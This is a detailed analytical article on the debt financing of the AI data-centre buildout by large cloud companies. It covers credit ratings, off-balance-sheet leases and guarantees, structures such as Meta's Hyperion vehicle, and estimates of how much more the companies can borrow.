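This makes the assumption very hard to test before 2028. Free cash flow will be negative in 2027 whether S&P is right or the data centres turn out to be a poor investment. By the time cash flow shows which is true, the companies will have spent most of the money. S&P says it also watches how much companies earn from AI, whether demand lasts and whether they are building too much capacity, and those signs could change sooner.

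Over a few months in 2026, S&P raised its forecast for hyperscalers' capex and pushed back the expected recovery in their cash flow. Earlier in the year it expected the usual five hyperscalers to increase their capex to $1 trillion by 2029, and their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. By August it expected capex of more than $1.3 trillion in 2027 and a recovery in 2029. The August figure includes SpaceX, but one extra company is unlikely to account for most of the change.

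#### How the downgrade thresholds work

S&P sets limits on how much debt a company can take on before the agency lowers its rating. It compares each company's debt and debt-like commitments with its EBITDA, which is roughly what the business earns before paying for investment, interest and tax. The limit depends on the company's business and its current rating. A company rated AAA can carry much less debt before losing that rating than a BBB company can before it falls to junk.

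An example with invented numbers shows why creditors care so much about earnings. Suppose S&P would downgrade a company once its debt exceeded twice its EBITDA. A company with $180 billion of debt and $100 billion of EBITDA could borrow another $20 billion without a downgrade. If its EBITDA grew by 10%, the limit would rise to $220 billion and it could borrow $40 billion. If its EBITDA fell by 10%, the limit would fall to $180 billion and it could not borrow any more without a downgrade.

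Amazon and Meta were already close to S&P's thresholds, 徐 reports. S&P kept their ratings high mainly because their existing businesses were very profitable and fairly predictable. Whether they stay below the thresholds depends mostly on whether earnings can keep up with capex. It also depends on what S&P counts as debt. In mid-2026 the usual five companies had about $2.8 trillion of spending commitments on top of their debt as measured by Moody's, which leaves out most of those commitments.

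### Why S&P acted on Oracle and Meta

Before July, S&P rated Oracle BBB with a negative outlook. The DESK reports that S&P thought Oracle had weaker cash flow and more leverage than the other hyperscalers. In July, S&P cut the rating to BBB-. The price of default protection on Oracle hit a record that month, partly because traders worried that cheap Chinese AI models would reduce the profit from renting out computing power.

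One more cut would make Oracle junk at S&P. That alone would probably not remove its bonds from the main investment-grade indices, which combine the ratings of all three big agencies, because the other two rated Oracle one notch higher in July. But some funds have stricter rules and might have to sell after a single downgrade.

Meta's finances are far stronger, so S&P's decision about it is better evidence about AI returns. On 19 October, S&P's top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings, according to *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026). Eleven days later, after Meta published its third-quarter results, S&P changed its outlook on the company from stable to negative but left the rating at AA-. A negative outlook at S&P generally means at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade over the next two years or so.

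Besides high capex and negative free cash flow, S&P cited Meta's limited ability to make money from AI. This was a significant judgement because S&P normally assumes that these investments will pay off. It suggests that S&P will drop that assumption for some companies sooner than its models require. But S&P was warning only that Meta might become a slightly weaker borrower, not that it might fail to repay. Even a one-notch downgrade would leave Meta at A+, six notches above junk.

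### How far profits and orders answer the creditors

The companies can point to rapid growth in earnings. By Brill's count, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. They have added about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of annual EBITDA, which is low compared with most companies.

That comparison is a good guide to their ability to repay but a much weaker one to the return on AI. EBITDA includes earnings from advertising, online shopping and older cloud services, some of which would have grown anyway. It also excludes depreciation, and therefore the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. The companies paid for most of the early build-out with their own cash, so the rise in debt is much smaller than the amount they invested.

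Cloud companies can also point to their order backlogs, the services that customers have agreed to buy but have not yet received. A signed order is better evidence of demand than a forecast because a customer has promised to pay a specific amount. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, 徐 reports.

But that order averages a little over $10 billion a year, while Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so some of that money may come back to Amazon as cloud revenue. The order shows that Anthropic wants the computing power, but its ability to pay for all ten years depends on its customers and on investors continuing to fund it.

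Liu Yanjun, a managing director at S&P, thought that AI's progress was real but that investment might have run ahead of demand. Moody's found that spending on computing power and infrastructure far exceeded the revenue from AI applications. The data centres could still avoid losses, since companies have to build capacity before they can sell it. A large backlog would reassure lenders more if companies also disclosed how much of it comes from AI developers they have funded and how much customers can cancel.

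## The case that the companies owe more than their balance sheets show

The leverage figures that reassure bondholders depend on what counts as debt. A balance sheet lists what a company owes on a given date but leaves out most of what it has promised to pay later for things it has not yet received. Analysts call these promises off-balance-sheet obligations. Moody's put them at about $2.8 trillion for the usual five hyperscalers in 2026, up from $350 billion in 2023 (All-Weather Media, *Moody's warns of AI credit risks*, 2026). Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, added up the same companies' actual debt in July and got about $430 billion, less than a sixth as much.

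The strongest form of the case is that the companies will have to pay many of these bills even if demand for AI disappoints, so they have less room to cut back than their balance sheets suggest. This would hold even if some of the $2.8 trillion isn't debt. Some of the promises would also cost them money only in a downturn, when they would have the least to spare.

### How large the obligations are

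David Gonzales and Alastair Drake, the Moody's analysts who did the count, thought the speed of growth mattered as well as the size. In about a year, leases on data centres not yet built rose from $662 billion to more than $1 trillion, purchase commitments from $528 billion to $1.57 trillion, and guarantees from $51 billion to $137 billion. Alphabet's next quarterly filing alone raised Leung's count of leases and purchase commitments from $1.65 trillion to $2.14 trillion.

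Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that in November the Federal Reserve took its first close look at borrowing for data centres. The Fed added the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom to the usual five companies, and its total came to more than $3 trillion. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) then rebuilt that total from the seven companies' filings.

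| Count | Companies | Leases not yet begun | Purchase commitments | Guarantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung, July | usual five | $821bn | $829bn | not counted | $1.65tn |
| Moody's, September | usual five | over $1tn | $1.57tn | $137bn | about $2.8tn |
| Federal Reserve, November | usual five, Nvidia, Broadcom | over $1tn | over $2tn, including guarantees | in previous column | over $3tn |
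| Cape Fear Advisors, November | usual five, Nvidia, Broadcom | $1.14tn | $1.93tn | $115bn | $3.18tn |

The counts agree fairly well, but they all rely on what the companies disclose, so they aren't independent. They differ most on guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors found about $83 billion at the five companies where Moody's found $137 billion, so the two must define a guarantee differently.

In October Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said it was safe to assume that the companies had AI-linked debt S&P could not see, Jones reports. S&P may never learn of a liability if the company does not disclose it and S&P is not rating the deal that created it. Such hidden debt is plausible, because a promise can be too small for Alphabet to mention in its accounts and still be large enough to keep a data-centre developer solvent. But Habib had no estimate of the amount, so investors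 have a reason for caution but cannot tell from his warning how much debt to add.

### Leases that have not begun

Hyperscalers often sign a lease before the developer has built the data centre. The developer needs the signature early because lenders are much more willing to fund construction once a creditworthy tenant has promised to pay rent. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records no lease liability until the developer hands over the building. The tenant then records the present value of the rent, which is less than the sum of the payments because most of them are years away.

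In a hypothetical 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, the tenant promises $15 billion, and a count like the Fed's includes all of it. If the tenant discounts the rent at 6%, it records a liability of about $9.7 billion on the day the lease begins. The day before, it records nothing, although the contract already binds it.

Even after a lease begins, the liability may not look like debt. Accountants treat a finance lease, which is close to a purchase, much like a loan. They list other leases, called operating leases, as a separate liability that many simple measures of leverage leave out.

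If all $1.14 trillion of the leases that Cape Fear Advisors counted were structured like this invented one, they would add about $740 billion of liabilities as they began. The Fed expects the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. The leases alone could therefore nearly double what the companies owe over several years, though the companies may repay some of today's bonds in the meantime. This is the most convincing part of the case, because the liabilities will appear on the balance sheets without any new decision by the companies, unless a developer finishes so late that the tenant can cancel.

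### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as chips, electricity or construction work. Many are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, and Nvidia has $279 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity.

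A company that commits to a purchase normally records a liability only when the supplier delivers, and it often pays soon afterwards. The commitment becomes debt only if the company borrows the money to pay. Accountants make an exception for goods a company plans to sell. If Nvidia had promised to buy parts for more than it could recover by selling them, it would have to record the expected loss straight away.

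These contracts make it easy to count the same dollar twice. If Amazon orders chips for delivery in 2027, the order is a purchase commitment today and capex in 2027. Adding the $1.57 trillion of commitments to S&P's capex forecast of $1.3 trillion for that year would therefore overstate the companies' future spending.

The commitments are more useful as a guide to how quickly spending could fall. If AI revenue disappointed, a company with no signed orders could cut its capex within a few months, but one with hundreds of billions of dollars of orders would have to keep paying, renegotiate or find someone else to take the goods. Leung rejects the idea that these contracts are debt but agrees that they are not optional spending plans.

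### Guarantees for weaker companies

A guarantee is a promise to pay if another company doesn't, or if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. It lets a weak company borrow using a stronger one's credit. For example, TeraWulf builds and runs data centres, and Fluidstack, a start-up, rents computing power from it to serve large AI customers. 徐 reports that Alphabet has promised to support part of Fluidstack's lease payments and has received shares in TeraWulf. TeraWulf's lenders therefore rely partly on Alphabet, which is neither the borrower nor the tenant.

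Nvidia has given the largest guarantee on record. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building an eight-gigawatt data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia, which is supplying the chips, promised on 17 August to pay up to $105 billion if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, and it shrinks over 20 years.

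A company that guarantees another's payments generally records a liability for what it expects the guarantee to cost, or what the guarantee would be worth to an outsider, rather than the most it could have to pay. If default looks unlikely, the liability may be a small fraction of that maximum. The company has to record more as a payout becomes more likely, so the liability can grow quickly just as the economy or the AI industry gets worse.

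Guarantees made up only about 4% of Cape Fear Advisors' total, or 7% including Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came after the filings Cape Fear used. But they are riskier than their size suggests. A company that pays rent gets to use a data centre, while one that pays out on a guarantee may get only a site that a failed customer no longer wants. If OpenAI could not pay its rent in Ohio, demand for AI chips would probably be weak too, and Nvidia would have to pay while its own sales were falling.

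Critics call much of this financing circular, because the same few companies invest in one another, buy from one another and guarantee one another's bills. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and is its largest cloud supplier. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to a $6.3 billion deal that requires it to buy, through early 2032, any computing capacity that its customer CoreWeave cannot sell. The deal made lenders more comfortable with CoreWeave's chips as collateral, which helped CoreWeave borrow to buy more chips from Nvidia.

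A purchase is weaker evidence of demand when the seller has helped to pay for it, as with Anthropic's order from Amazon. Such circular deals are not necessarily bad. Carmakers have long lent money to their buyers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have customers of their own.

### Loans secured on chips

Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, by Chicago Booth's estimate. Lenders find this collateral hard to value. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* explains that AI chips are rented out through private deals, good price indices are few, and no active derivatives market shows what investors expect the chips to be worth later. Most banks therefore look for a promise from an investment-grade company and give the chips less weight.

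Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which an equipment company rents racks of chips to Anthropic. It raised $34.5 billion in three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
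| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no guarantee |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. Suppose Anthropic defaulted before the equipment company had repaid any principal, and the racks sold for a hypothetical $12 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive that money plus the remaining $18 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay its maximum of $29 billion, and the A1 and A2 investors would lose $1 billion between them.

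The equipment company owes the $34.5 billion. Anthropic has a lease, which it must record once it receives the racks, and Broadcom has provided a guarantee. An investor who looked only at Broadcom's reported debt would miss a risk of up to $29 billion.

Amazon's planned financing of up to $80 billion, secured on the hardware it buys, would be much larger. $80 billion is more than a third of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 and nearly twice its cash shortfall over the twelve months to September. If Amazon borrows the money itself, the loan will appear on its balance sheet as ordinary debt, even though it is secured. If a separate company borrows to buy the hardware and then rents it to Amazon, Amazon will report a lease.

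### Meta's Hyperion campus

Special-purpose vehicles combine several of these devices. A vehicle borrows in its own name, so its sponsor (the technology company that set it up) is not directly responsible for the loan. Under American rules, the sponsor must put the vehicle's debt on its own balance sheet if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and has a significant share of the gains or losses. Owning less than half of the vehicle is not enough by itself to keep the debt off the sponsor's balance sheet, but it makes it easier to argue that someone else is in control.

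Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, and Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, set out who does what:

| Role | Who |
|---|---|
| Owners | Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl (80%) and Meta (20%) |
| Borrower | Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle, which raised about $27bn in October 2025 |
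| Main lender | Funds run by PIMCO, which put in about $18bn |
| Tenant | Meta, from 2029 |
| Guarantor of the site's value | Meta |

Meta owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Debt pays for roughly 90% of the $30 billion cost. Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, calculates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every dollar it owes its lenders. If that cash fell by about 11%, the project would have just enough to pay them.

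The bonds run until 2049, so the lenders wanted 20 years of rent. Meta, the tenant, did not want to commit to one site for that long while the technology was changing so fast. They settled on five four-year leases. At each renewal date Meta can leave all or part of the campus, but it must then put that part up for sale and pay the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. This promise is called the residual value guarantee.

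Suppose that at one renewal date the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion and Beignet still owes exactly that much. Both numbers are invented. If Meta leaves, the result depends on what the campus sells for:

| Sale price | Meta pays | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|
| $22bn | nothing | $20bn |
| $15bn | $5bn | $20bn |
| $5bn | $15bn | $20bn |

The lenders get all their money back in every row as long as Meta can pay. Their risk depends mostly on Meta and only slightly on the buildings, which is why S&P rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta's own. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Meta could owe at most $28 billion on its guarantees.

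Meta is most likely to want to leave if it has more computing capacity than it needs. Other companies would probably have spare capacity too, so the campus would sell for little and Meta would owe a lot under the guarantee. Meta might then spend less by renewing the lease and leaving part of the site idle. The right to leave every four years is therefore worth much less in an AI slump than it seems.

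Meta does not yet show the future rent or the guarantee as a liability. The leases have not begun, and Meta says payments under the guarantee "are not probable". Once the first lease starts, Meta will have to record four years of rent, and more only if it is reasonably certain to renew.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta's reported leverage is too low because Meta is certain to owe either the rent or the payment under the guarantee. This is slightly too strong, since Meta could leave, sell the campus for more than the minimum and owe nothing further. But that would happen only if the site had kept its value, so it offers little reassurance to an investor worried about a slump.

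Adding the two liabilities together also overstates the risk. If Meta left after four years, it could owe money under the guarantee, but it wouldn't owe rent for the remaining 16.

Beignet pays 6.58% on its debt, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. An extra percentage point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, and he estimates the total extra interest at more than $5 billion. Meta bears that cost through higher rent.

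He thinks Meta accepted the cost mainly to protect its credit rating and share price, because investors value it more like a software company than an owner of buildings. That may be right, but it assumes shareholders overlook commitments that Meta describes in its filings. Some of the extra interest also pays for the right to leave, which ordinary bonds would not have given Meta.

Few deals are structured exactly like this. In June 2026 Eufinger and Sakasai put the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion. The most prominent deals were Hyperion and an Oracle package for AI sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Most of Moody's $2.8 trillion is ordinary leases and orders.

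### Many deals that depend on the same customers

Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, worries less about whether Meta can pay than about how many other investments rely on it. Someone who owns technology shares, corporate bonds and a private credit fund could see all three lose value together if the bonds and the fund both finance data centres for the same few tenants, even though the owner may think of them as separate bets.

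Schmedders argues that a fall in technology spending could become a credit crisis even while tenants such as Meta and Microsoft kept paying their rent. If one of them cut its spending plans, investors would mark down several data-centre deals at once, because each data centre would look less likely to keep its tenant or find a new one. Lenders would become more reluctant to finance new projects and refinance old ones, and companies that needed to replace their loans would then be in trouble.

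His best example is S&P's decision on 30 October to lower its outlook on Beignet and Sopaipilla when it lowered its outlook on Meta. Sopaipilla is a vehicle that raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the project and Meta owns the rest. The two campuses are in different states and have different majority owners, but doubts about Meta still affected the lenders to both.

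CoreWeave, a weaker company, has the same problem. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, and one of its loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. If customers do not renew, CoreWeave will need new ones to cover the loan's last two years. Savers may own some of CoreWeave's debt without knowing it. Its lenders have included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, as well as the Canadian pension manager CDPQ, and a Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of its bonds in August.

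The Fed found a similar spread of risk. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier layers of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. That figure includes a lot of ordinary lending, so it is a poor guide to how much the banks could lose. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was more concerned that nobody could easily tell where the losses would fall, because investors who can't tell may sell everything connected with AI.

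There is good evidence that these deals would lose value together, but weaker evidence that a credit crisis would follow. S&P's change of outlook was a mild warning about highly rated debt, and a life insurer can wait out a fall in the debt's value. A crisis would need large holders who had borrowed heavily or had to repay their own investors at short notice, and Schmedders gives few figures on either.

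He also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Some of that gap is the owners' missed profit, so their lenders would lose much less than $4.9 trillion.

PIMCO's own trades fit either view. By late October it had sold about half of its Hyperion debt and half of a $10 billion holding in an Oracle data centre, both at a profit. PIMCO, a large lender, evidently wanted less exposure to a few tenants, but other investors were willing to buy and now bear the risk.

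### How much of it is really debt

The most careful replies accept the numbers but object to the word "debt". Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, reported an earlier count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and compared the practice to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using special-purpose vehicles to conceal debts and losses. Leung reproduced Nikkei's total from the companies' public filings and found that it consisted entirely of leases and purchase commitments. The comparison with Enron is poor because Enron broke accounting rules and misled its investors. Stanciuc also notes that the technology companies' practice is legal.

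Moody's acknowledges that the companies follow the rules and that some of the commitments will never cost them any cash. The Fed warns that its total is "not directly comparable" with debt, because it adds up payments due over decades without discounting them. Dividing $2.8 trillion by the companies' EBITDA would not correctly measure their leverage.

S&P's ratings already account for some of these obligations because, as Nangle describes, its downgrade thresholds cover leases and power contracts as well as debt. Moving a data centre into a separate vehicle therefore does little to improve a company's rating if S&P knows about the deal, though S&P cannot adjust for obligations it does not know about. In October, Habib saw no need to change any ratings to account for hidden liabilities, and thought the bigger danger was that AI profits would not arrive. S&P's later warning on Meta does not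 contradict him, because it rested on other concerns.

Many of the commitments also pay for assets that will earn money. A cloud company can rent out the computing power in a data centre it leases, and the income may cover the rent several times over. That is a good reason not to treat the whole commitment as a loss, but a weaker reason to leave it out of debt. A company that borrows to build a data centre also earns income from it, and still counts the full bond as debt.

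The size of the commitments matters less than the finances of the company that made them. Microsoft had $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun, the most of the seven companies in Cape Fear Advisors' count, but it also has the strongest finances of the hyperscalers. Oracle, which S&P rates one notch above junk, has much less room for error and could lose its investment-grade rating over leases that Microsoft could easily carry.

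## The case that the borrowers and the market can carry the debt

Most of the hyperscalers are much stronger than Oracle, and some analysts think they have used only a small part of their borrowing capacity. JPMorgan estimated in August that the companies could issue about $1.7 trillion more investment-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, put the figure for six companies at about $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than five times the $279 billion of bonds that her firm expected the hyperscalers to sell in all of 2026.

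Aliaga argues that debt is a good way to pay for data centres that will last five, ten or more years. The companies owe less relative to their earnings than the average investment-grade borrower, and signed customer orders at the three largest cloud companies are growing faster than their capex. She also thinks borrowing could make the AI boom more sustainable, because the companies would not have to pay for everything out of their own cash. JPMorgan's analysis in June similarly described the borrowing as a strategic choice. Fortune (2026) reports that, on this view, the companies are borrowing while conditions are good and can pay the debt down later.

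### How analysts estimate the room to borrow

The usual method starts with a company's EBITDA. An analyst multiplies it by the highest leverage that suits a given credit rating, then subtracts the debt the company already has:

room to borrow = leverage limit × EBITDA − existing debt

Gross leverage is based on all of a company's debt. Net leverage is based on debt minus cash, so selling a bond doesn't raise it until the company spends the money.

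In a podcast that Goldman Sachs (2026) recorded on 3 August, Amanda Lynam, who leads the bank's credit strategy research, estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $2 trillion more. She assumed that they could go up to net leverage of 2 or gross leverage of 3, which she considers reasonable for an investment-grade company.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Take an invented company with $150 billion of EBITDA, $100 billion of debt and $60 billion of cash. Its net debt is $40 billion, so at a net limit of 2 it can borrow 2 × 150 − 40 = $260 billion more. Other limits and other earnings give very different results:

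| EBITDA | Net limit of 1 | Net limit of 2 | Gross limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120bn (20% lower) | $80bn | $200bn | $260bn |
| $150bn | $110bn | $260bn | $350bn |
| $195bn (30% higher) | $155bn | $350bn | $485bn |

A net limit of 1 is realistic for a company that wants to keep a very high rating. S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025) set the downgrade threshold for Alphabet at that level. Alphabet then had $95.3 billion of cash and $14 billion of debt, and S&P calculated that its net debt could rise by more than $200 billion before reaching the threshold.

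Goldman's $2 trillion therefore includes a lot of debt that the strongest companies probably couldn't take on without being downgraded. They may not mind a downgrade. Lynam notes that they talk about strong balance sheets but typically don't commit to a particular rating or leverage target. Their existing bondholders would mind more, because someone who bought Alphabet's 100-year bond when it was rated AA+ could end up holding much riskier debt.

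The earnings forecast is the other weak point. Brill, the Invesco fund manager, cites projections that the hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. At that rate, the invented company's EBITDA would grow about 2.2 times, to $330 billion. If its net debt stayed the same, its room to borrow under a net debt limit of twice EBITDA would rise from $260 billion to about $620 billion. But much of the growth would have to come from the data centres that the debt pays for. If AI revenue disappoints, the company will already have taken on the debt and will have less room to borrow than it expected.

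EBITDA also ignores the cost of replacing equipment, which matters more for AI chips than for longer-lasting assets. Lynam points to drug and telecoms companies that deliberately took on more debt. But if the invented company has to spend $60 billion a year replacing chips, only $90 billion of its $150 billion EBITDA is left for interest, tax and repaying debt. Net debt of $300 billion would be twice its EBITDA but 3.3 times that remaining cash, so a leverage limit that suits a telecoms company may be too generous for this one.

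### Earnings have nearly kept up with debt

The best evidence that the companies have managed the borrowing well so far is that, by Brill's figures, they added $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of annual EBITDA. Borrowing at that ratio raises their leverage, which LPL Financial found was often only 0.4 to 0.7 after a bond sale. But however long the pattern continued, leverage would only approach 1.13, well short of 2.

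Brill expects the companies' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, as capex growth slows and operating cash flow rises. If they fell short by another $200 billion in 2028, the two shortfalls together would use up less than a quarter of JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion. The companies would probably sell more than $400 billion of bonds, because companies also borrow to repay old debt or build up cash.

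S&P also expects no recovery in cash flow before 2029. But both forecasts rely on capex growing more slowly from about 2028, and recent capex forecasts have been far too low. In December 2025 Bank of America expected the hyperscalers to spend $632 billion in 2029, according to Fortune (2025), but four of them now plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026.

Cash from operations has been growing quickly too. Bank of America expected it to reach $1.1 trillion in 2029, while JPMorgan's June forecast was already above $900 billion for 2027. That growth could cover part of another capex overshoot. But if capex keeps beating forecasts by this much, Brill's prediction of a return to positive cash flow by 2029 looks optimistic.

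### Strong companies' room does not help weak ones

A ratio for the whole group can hide one company in serious trouble. Suppose one hyperscaler added $60 billion of the group's $365 billion in new debt since the end of 2024, but only $10 billion of its $323 billion in added EBITDA. The group's ratio would still be 1.13, but that company would have added $6 of debt for each extra dollar of EBITDA, and the others combined slightly less than $1.

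The borrowers differ a lot. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose by 33% to $161.4 billion in the year to June. Its second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion is a much worse guide than cash flow to what it can borrow, because it included $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Such gains don't bring in cash to pay interest unless Amazon sells some of its stake.

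Meta (2026) reported that its long-term debt rose by more than 40% in six months, from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion at the end of June. Its quarterly free cash flow fell over the same period from $14.1 billion to $0.8 billion. But Meta still had $90.3 billion of cash and securities, more than its long-term debt, so it looked almost debt-free on net leverage.

Oracle lost its BBB rating from S&P in July. S&P expects the company's leverage to be around 4.5 in the financial year to May 2027, above the limit of 4 for that rating, PPC Land reports. S&P's measure is much stricter than most investors' leverage figures because it includes $260 billion of leases that have not begun. Oracle's plan to sell $20 billion of shares helped bring S&P's forecast down from 4.8.

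S&P thought that Alphabet and Microsoft had the most room to borrow, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). Oracle cannot use Microsoft's share of the $1.7 trillion, and Microsoft might not use it either, because it has not sold a bond since 2017.

Some of the optimism extends to the group's weaker borrowers. JPMorgan continued to recommend Oracle's bonds after the downgrade, when their spreads were close to junk levels. Erica Spear, a strategist at the bank, thought they were good value compared with other hyperscalers' bonds and was willing to be patient, 金融界 reports. Her judgement is about the bonds' price, and it could be right even if Oracle has little room to borrow more.

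The strongest companies can also sell shares if their debt grows too large. Alphabet's $84.75 billion share offering amounted to about 1.8% of its market value, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026). At half the share price, raising the same amount would still have taken less than 4%. In late 2025 J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that debt was below 5% of enterprise value (roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt) at all but one of the main AI companies. Alphabet's figures are reassuring, but a company whose shares have collapsed may be unable to raise much money this way when it most needs to.

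### Why Goldman's estimate for the dollar market is lower

Lynam thinks American bond investors will become reluctant to hold so much debt from a few borrowers long before the companies reach $2 trillion. She does not think the companies' finances are the main constraint.

To estimate that point, she compared the hyperscalers with the three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade index, all of them banks. None has more than $175 billion of bonds in the index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. If the five usual hyperscalers all grew to the banks' size in the index, they could add about $510 billion of dollar bonds. This implies that they already have roughly $365 billion in the index (5 × $175 billion − $510 billion).

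| Estimate | Companies | What sets the limit | Extra debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, by leverage | hyperscalers | Net leverage of 2 or gross leverage of 3 | about $2tn |
| JPMorgan | hyperscalers | The point where investors may worry more about concentration | about $1.7tn |
| JPMorgan's asset-management arm | six | No obvious strain on the companies' finances | about $1.5tn |
| Goldman Sachs, by market size | five | As much debt in the US index as the largest banks | about $510bn |

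Goldman's two estimates are consistent, since a company can afford more debt than investors in one market want to buy. The gap between Goldman's $510 billion and JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion is harder to explain, because ANI describes JPMorgan's limit as a concentration limit too. The two banks therefore seem to disagree about how much debt investors will accept from one borrower.

Goldman's figures imply that the index is worth about $7.6 trillion. If the five companies added $1.7 trillion of bonds to it, they would make up about 22% of the index, or more than 4% each on average, which is nearly twice the share of the largest bank today. The disagreement is smaller if JPMorgan's figure includes bonds sold in other currencies.

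Goldman's benchmark of bank-sized borrowing is useful but not a firm limit. Investment-grade indices generally don't cap each borrower's share, though some high-yield indices cap it at 2% or 3%. Goldman's *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) said the size of these constraints was "still heavily debated". J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects hyperscalers to approach 10% of the US investment-grade market by 2030, up from about 5% in September. That would be close to Goldman's benchmark, since five borrowers at 2.3% each would make up 11.5%.

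Some of Lynam's clients think even $510 billion is too high, because they already own a lot of technology shares and because the hyperscalers sell more long-dated bonds, which carry more risk per dollar. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* argues instead that the new bonds help investors diversify, because these companies used to be a much smaller part of the bond market than of the stock market. Whether they do depends on what the buyer already owns, since the bonds give a life insurer with few shares something new but mostly add to the existing exposure of a pension fund with a large holding in Alphabet.

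Goldman expects the companies to spend $5.8 trillion, but they will pay for most of their capex from their own cash. If they borrowed a third of the $5.8 trillion, close to the share Lynam expects for 2026, they would need about $1.9 trillion, and the $510 billion would cover roughly a quarter of that. Tiger Brokers' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence* is too gloomy because it compares the $510 billion with the full $5.8 trillion and calls it a minuscule fraction.

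Lynam expects the rest to come from bonds in other currencies, special-purpose vehicles and private funds. Private funds worldwide have raised about $4.5 trillion that they have not yet invested. Only part of this could go to data centres, since investors have set some of it aside for buying companies and ordinary property. Even so, she is not worried about the companies' ability to raise money, and she saw plenty of room left in the dollar market until well into 2027.

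### Whether a higher price brings in enough buyers

JPMorgan and Goldman also interpret the rise in hyperscalers' spreads differently. JPMorgan thinks investors have been repricing the bonds because companies are issuing them faster. It also thinks insurers, which are among the main buyers of long-dated debt, have not reached their limits on holding these companies' debt.

Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman, saw insurers pulling back. In the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. Ablon thought concentration limits and the bonds' poor performance might be among the reasons.

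Both accounts could be right. An insurer that is allowed to buy more may still wait because it expects the next bond to be cheaper. Wider spreads should eventually bring insurers back if price is the main problem, but they won't help much if insurers have reached their internal limits.

The order books offer some support for JPMorgan's view. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* reports that, in the sales it compared, investors ordered 4.5 times the 30-year bonds that Oracle offered, 3.6 times Meta's and 4.6 times Alphabet's. The average for all new investment-grade bonds in the year to date was just under 3 times. Demand was weaker for Amazon's unexpected sale in July, where orders were 2.5 times the amount offered. Orders overstate real demand, but they probably do so for other companies' bonds too, so the comparison is more useful than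 any single number.

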